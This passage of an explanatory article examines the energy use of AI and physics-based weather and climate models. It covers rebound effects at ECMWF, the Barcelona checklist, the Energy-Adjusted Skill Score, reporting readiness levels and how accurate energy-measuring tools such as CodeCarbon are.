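The extra levels used three-quarters of the expected saving, reducing it from 40% to about 10%. Economists call this a rebound effect. When the extra use exceeds the expected saving, total consumption rises.

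In return, ECMWF got better forecasts. Rodwell, Diamantakis and colleagues (2021), in *IFS upgrade provides more skilful ensemble forecasts*, report that many scores improved by 0.5 to 2%, and those for temperature in the stratosphere by 5 to 20%. A few worsened by up to 1%, including those for temperature near the ground in the tropics. ECMWF added the extra levels deliberately, which is easy to defend for a public weather service.

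Two years later, ECMWF increased its computing much further. It halved the ensemble's grid spacing from 18 to 9 kilometres, which requires four times as many points and roughly twice as many time steps. ECMWF reports that it also raised the number of members in its extended-range forecasts from 51 to 101 and began running them daily instead of twice a week, which increased the weekly total from 102 forecasts to 707. The centre had a new supercomputer by then, so single precision explains only a small part of the growth. But the upgrades suggest that a weather centre tends to use whatever computing it can get.

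### Could cheap AI forecasts raise total energy use?

Colfescu and colleagues warn that forecasts that use less energy could encourage enough extra use to cancel or exceed the saving. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) makes the same argument about AI models that anyone can download and modify, because people can end up running more experiments when each run takes fewer resources. Weather modellers already plan to use the extra capacity. For example, Pathak, Kurth and colleagues presented ensembles with thousands of members as one of FourCastNet's main benefits.

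Running more forecasts is unlikely, on its own, to cancel a thousandfold energy saving. ECMWF would have to run about 51,000 AIFS members twice a day to use as much energy as the physics-based ensemble. An ensemble much smaller than that could still give better warnings of rare storms. Running a thousand members twice a day would use about 20,000 kWh a year, or 2% of the estimate for the physics-based ensemble.

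Training is more likely to raise total energy use. A million kilowatt-hours, about what the physics-based ensemble uses in a year, would power 76 training runs like that of AIFS-CRPS or 17 like Pangu-Weather's. It would cover only about a quarter of the energy projected for training the 13-billion-parameter AERIS until it stops improving. Dozens of companies, universities and weather services now train their own models, and most of those models don't replace a physics-based forecast.

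At ECMWF, the increase is small so far. In the first year, training and running the AIFS ensemble adds about 1.4% to the estimated annual energy of the physics-based ensemble, or about 7% including development runs and the rest of the servers. Each of the 51 physics-based forecasts accounts for about 2% of that energy, so ECMWF could offset the AI model's first year by dropping one of them, or four for the higher figure.

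## The Barcelona checklist and the skill-energy score: how energy and savings are reported

Mozaffari and colleagues listed the training compute of twelve leading AI weather and climate models in 2026, but had no figure in kilowatt-hours for any of them. Three entries have no compute figure. The other nine give processors and time, but two are incomplete. ClimaX's entry lacks the pretraining time, and Aardvark Weather's gives 100 hours on A100s but not the number of GPUs. Dainelli and colleagues point out that all nine cover only the final training run.

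Figures for forecast energy are just as hard to find. In October 2026, Colfescu and colleagues found no published measurement for any of the six weather systems they assessed and could reconstruct a figure for only four. Siegert partly filled the gap in November by measuring five models. Pangu-Weather is the only model in both studies. Colfescu and colleagues put its five-day forecast at 0.41 watt-hours on a V100, and Siegert's fp32 measurement works out at 0.35 watt-hours on a newer consumer GPU. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the chips differ, and both figures cover only the GPU.

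Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, writes in *Can AI developments really be green?* that it is still undecided whether the environmental impact of AI should include hardware, development, training and inference.

### What climate modellers report

Climate modellers are further ahead in reporting energy use. Centres taking part in CMIP6 could voluntarily report theirs in a common unit, joules per simulated year, through a project called CPMIP. Eight of 45 institutions supplied all the data needed to calculate a carbon total, according to *Energy and CO2 Footprint of Climate Model Intercomparison Projects* (Palomas, Utrera and colleagues, 2026). One of the eight, Britain's Natural Environment Research Council, reported zero emissions because it bought all its electricity on a green tariff. Under that accounting, halving a model's energy use would not reduce reported emissions,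 so a report also needs to give the energy used in kilowatt-hours.

The CPMIP data also show why climate modellers have to measure energy use. Across 13 models, it ranged from 7 to 464 kWh per simulated year, and its correlation with grid resolution was only 0.11. Two British centres measured the same model, UKESM1, and one centre's figure was 1.88 times the other's.

Even a measured figure depends on what it includes. Palomas and colleagues worked through a climate simulation with a five-kilometre grid on MareNostrum 5, where one simulated year uses 475 servers for 24 hours. Each server draws 900 watts while working and 390 watts while idle. The energy column below excludes cooling, but the emissions include it through a PUE of 1.08.

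| What the figure counts | kWh per simulated year | kg CO2e per simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the power above idle | 5,800 | 848 |
| All the power the servers draw | 10,300 | 1,502 |
| All the power, plus embodied carbon | 10,300 | 2,469 |

For CMIP7, the next round, a task team has asked centres to include tuning and discarded simulations, which CMIP6's carbon total left out. But it gives priority to the power above idle and excludes embodied carbon. Palomas and colleagues recommend counting all the power, and for AI training they are surely right. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues found that an eight-GPU server used 280 watt-hours during a short training run and 204 when idle for the same length of time. Counting only the difference would give 76 watt-hours, about a quarter of the training total. The GPUs were busy only about 14% of the time, so this kind of accounting leaves out the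 largest share of energy for networks that keep the GPUs waiting most.

### The Barcelona checklist

Dainelli and colleagues, at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, published a checklist for machine learning in Earth science in September 2026. It has eleven questions, each placed at the earliest stage of a project where the answer is useful. They italicized the four they consider most pressing.

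| Stage | Questions, in short |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Does the benefit justify the carbon? Could we adapt an existing model? |
| Data | *Do we need every input?* Do we need this resolution, area and period? |
| Training | *Do we record every experiment?* Do we track emissions? Do we use a tool to choose settings? *Have we profiled how the software uses the hardware?* |
| Evaluation | Would a smaller model or less data be enough? |
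| Reporting | *Have we published the energy and carbon of the whole project?* |
| Deployment | Have we shared the model, code and data? |

Each question in the checklist comes with examples. For the question about inputs, Dainelli and colleagues cite a study of cloud cover in which networks with 4 to 10 inputs matched one with all 24. For the one about profiling, they recommend measuring the arithmetic rate as a share of the chip's peak rate, which works only if developers use the peak for their number format.

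Teams mark each question "done", "aware", "no" or "not applicable". The checklist has no pass mark, and outsiders can't check most of the answers, so it is more useful for planning a project than for judging a finished one.

It also lists twelve metrics, most of them familiar quantities such as GPU-hours, PUE and embodied carbon. One exception is the pragmatic scaling factor, a multiplier that developers choose and apply to the final run to cover failed experiments, debugging and tests that nobody recorded. For GraphCast's estimated 2,890 kWh, a factor of 2 gives 5,780 kWh and a factor of 10 gives 28,900 kWh. Language-model developers have reported development shares that would support either factor. The choice of factor can therefore affect the total more than any error in the power figure. Supercomputers normally log the GPU-hours of every job, so a team that trains on one could add up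 its runs instead of guessing.

Another metric, the energy-to-accuracy ratio, is the energy used per unit of skill gained. Keisler's model, used here as the baseline, has a five-day error equal to 18% of the error from forecasting the seasonal average. GraphCast's error is 11% on the same measure, and it took about 2,850 kWh more to train, or roughly 400 kWh per percentage point. Pangu-Weather's error is 13%, at more than 12,000 kWh per point. A different baseline would change both results, so the ratio works best for comparing configurations of one model, as Dainelli and colleagues intended.

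### Skill per kilowatt-hour

Colfescu and colleagues propose a single number, the Energy-Adjusted Skill Score, for ranking systems that do the same task:

**skill = 1 ÷ (1 + error ratio)**

**score = skill ÷ energy in kWh**

For weather models, the error ratio is the five-day error as a share of the seasonal average's. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and the seasonal average has 0.5. GraphCast's error ratio is 0.111 and a five-day forecast uses an estimated 0.00112 kWh:

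skill = 1 ÷ 1.111 = 0.900

score = 0.900 ÷ 0.00112 = 803

With GraphCast's training spread over a year of four forecasts a day, each forecast carries another 2.0 kWh, and the score drops to 0.45.

| Model | Skill | kWh per forecast, no training | Score | kWh per forecast, with training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler (2022) | 0.849 | 0.000062 | 13,600 | 0.025 | 33 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.886 | 0.00041 | 2,170 | 42 | 0.02 |
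| GraphCast | 0.900 | 0.0011 | 803 | 2.0 | 0.45 |

Pangu-Weather falls from second place to last. By the same formula, it would overtake GraphCast again only after each model had made about 85 million forecasts.

Colfescu and colleagues don't rank GenCast on the score that includes training energy. When training energy is excluded, GenCast scores 3.0, far below the others, partly because they count the energy used by all 50 ensemble members. If its training took 520 to 1,900 kWh, its score with training included would be about 0.6 to 1.4, better than GraphCast's 0.45.

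Colfescu and colleagues warn that a system can score highly by using very little energy, even if its forecasts are poor. Skill varies by only 7% among these weather models, while forecast energy varies by a factor of nearly 5,000. The formula also understates differences in accuracy. GraphCast's error is 38% lower than Keisler's, but its skill is only 6% higher. A program that looked up the seasonal average using a millionth of a kilowatt-hour would score 500,000, higher than any model in the table.

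This happens with real climate models too. Of the 13 CMIP6 models with measured energy, the least skilful (IITM-ESM) ranks fourth on the skill-energy score, and the most skilful (CNRM-ESM2-1) ranks twelfth.

For this reason, Colfescu and colleagues want the score published with the skill and energy values behind it, preferably in a plot of skill against energy. On the plot they mark the Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system beats on both measures. When training energy is excluded, Keisler's model, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GenCast are all on the front, because each model that uses more energy is also more skilful. When it is included, Pangu-Weather drops off, because GraphCast is more accurate and uses less energy. This comparison is more useful than a score of 0.02, and it doesn't reward the seasonal average for using little energy.

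### Five levels of reporting

The same paper sets out five "Net-Zero Readiness Levels" for modelling centres. Each level includes the requirements of those below it, and a centre qualifies only with published evidence.

| Level | What the centre publishes |
|---|---|
| 1. Reported | Energy for at least one production workflow, with the measuring tool and the boundary |
| 2. Standardised | Energy in a common format, linked to the simulations it describes |
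| 3. Linked to skill | Energy alongside a skill measure from the same runs |
| 4. Contextualised | The facility's PUE and the carbon intensity of its electricity |
| 5. Complete and audited | One-off energy such as training, plus embodied carbon, with an outside audit |

Colfescu and colleagues applied the scale to 30 institutions with CMIP6 simulations. Nine reached level 2, all through CPMIP, and none reached level 3. The researchers found no published energy per simulated year for the other 21, though some of these may well have measured their energy use without publishing the figures.

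The scale suits AI models less well. It doesn't require training energy until level 5, so it would let a developer reach level 4 by reporting only forecast energy. For GraphCast, that would omit more than 99% of the total over a year of single forecasts. Developers can't yet reach level 2 either, because weather models have no common format like CPMIP. WeatherMixer is therefore limited to level 1, even though its developers published measured training energy, forecast errors, a PUE and a carbon intensity. A format for AI weather models would need to list training energy separately from the start.

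### CodeCarbon, Carbontracker and Green Algorithms

Free software can measure or estimate the energy used by most training runs. CodeCarbon and Carbontracker run alongside the training program and read the power sensors of Nvidia GPUs and Intel's energy counters for CPUs every 10 to 15 seconds. Green Algorithms is an online calculator that multiplies rated power by running time and the share of the hardware in use. It works for any chip and can be used before or after a run.

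Bouza Heguerte and colleagues compared all three tools with external meters while training an image network for one to two hours. The table gives each tool's result as a share of the metered energy, before any allowance for cooling. The Green Algorithms column comes from their published energy totals.

| Machine | GPUs busy | CodeCarbon | Carbontracker | Green Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight GPUs | 14% | 80% | 64% | 55% |
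| Server with three GPUs | 35% | 95% | 90% | 58% |
| Desktop with one GPU | 77% | 88% | 85% | 93% |

Green Algorithms underestimated the servers' energy use because it counts only the share of the hardware that the program uses, which leaves out much of the idle power. If the team had kept the calculator's default assumption of full use, the estimate would have been too high. Another calculator, MLCO2, assumes full use and gave 2.3 times the metered energy on the eight-GPU server.

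These are single runs of one small network, but Fischer found a similar shortfall of 20 to 30% for CodeCarbon in inference. Fischer suggests that tools could add a constant correction. The table is evidence against using the same correction everywhere, because CodeCarbon missed 20% of the energy on one machine and 5% on another.

A tool's default settings can affect the reported total as much as the sensors do. In the versions that Bouza Heguerte and colleagues tested, CodeCarbon ignored PUE except for cloud providers, Carbontracker applied 1.55 and Green Algorithms used 1.67 by default. For a supercomputer like HoreKa, with a PUE of 1.05, the Green Algorithms default would overstate the total by 59%. When CodeCarbon can't read the hardware, it assumes 50% of rated power, according to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on AI in education. Ordinary users of shared machines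 often lack permission to read the processor counters, so part of a figure described as "measured with CodeCarbon" may be an assumption.

The GPU sensors also introduce error, and its size can depend on how long the program runs. For a week of steady training, the more relevant figure is Nvidia's stated error of 5%, which tests cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) confirm. Gaps in the sensors' sampling matter mainly for very short programs. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) cites a correction for these gaps that changes measured energy by 35% on average, and by up to 65%.

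*Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares seven tools that measure or estimate electricity use and multiply it by a carbon intensity, usually an average for the country and year. The paper favours tools that "directly measure carbon emissions", but no software does that.

Measuring energy use with CodeCarbon or Carbontracker added about 1% to consumption in tests by Bouza Heguerte and colleagues. Each pass through the data took nearly the same energy, so a team could measure a few passes and multiply to estimate the total, as long as it did so separately for single-step and multi-step training.

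### What a claimed saving has to state

Suppose a team announces that a new method cuts training energy by 30%. A reader needs five pieces of information to judge that.

- **Skill.** Both versions should reach the same forecast error, on the same variables, lead times and grid. Otherwise the team may simply have trained a worse model.
- **Hardware.** Both should run on the same machine. Moving UKESM1 from the less efficient British centre to the other would "save" 47% with no change to the model.
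- **Measured energy.** Running time isn't enough. FourCastNet took a quarter fewer GPU-hours on H100s than on A100s and used about the same energy.
- **Boundary.** The percentage itself can depend on what the team counts. If a method cut the working power of a MareNostrum server from 900 to 798 watts with no change in running time, the saving would be 20% of the power above idle but only 11% of all the power.
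- **Repeats.** With sensor errors of around 5%, a 5% saving from one run of each version is weak evidence. Three runs of each would at least show how much the results vary.

For mixed precision, the team should also say whether the 32-bit version used TF32 or ordinary fp32.

Few published savings meet all of these conditions. Siegert's comparison of 16-bit and 32-bit forecasts comes close. It runs both on the same GPU, takes power readings from a sensor and measures skill over 52 start dates, but it covers only inference and only the GPU's power. The mixed-precision benchmarks on Frontier have whole-server readings and 128 runs, but they don't train a network. ASTRA matches GenCast's skill in a careful test, but its tenfold saving is in processor time converted between different chips.

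A team that waits for a windy night to start training will report lower emissions, but total emissions may not change. Palomas and colleagues note that supercomputers run close to full, so another job will probably take the earlier slot. Moving the work to a country with cleaner electricity, or capping power when the grid is dirty, is more likely to reduce the total.

### Requests, but few requirements

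Colfescu and colleagues report that *Nature Computational Science* has requested a carbon estimate with computational papers since 2023. The CMIP7 task team also requests data, and Palomas and colleagues want CMIP7 to make reporting mandatory. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* proposes that papers on AI in education report power and CO2 figures. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document their energy use, but a network that only forecasts the weather is unlikely to count as a general-purpose model.

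None of these requires the developers of a weather model to publish its training energy or to support a claimed saving with a measurement. Palomas and colleagues suggest building energy measurement into supercomputer job schedulers, so that every job record would include its energy use without any work by the modellers. A journal or a CMIP panel could then ask for the recorded figures.
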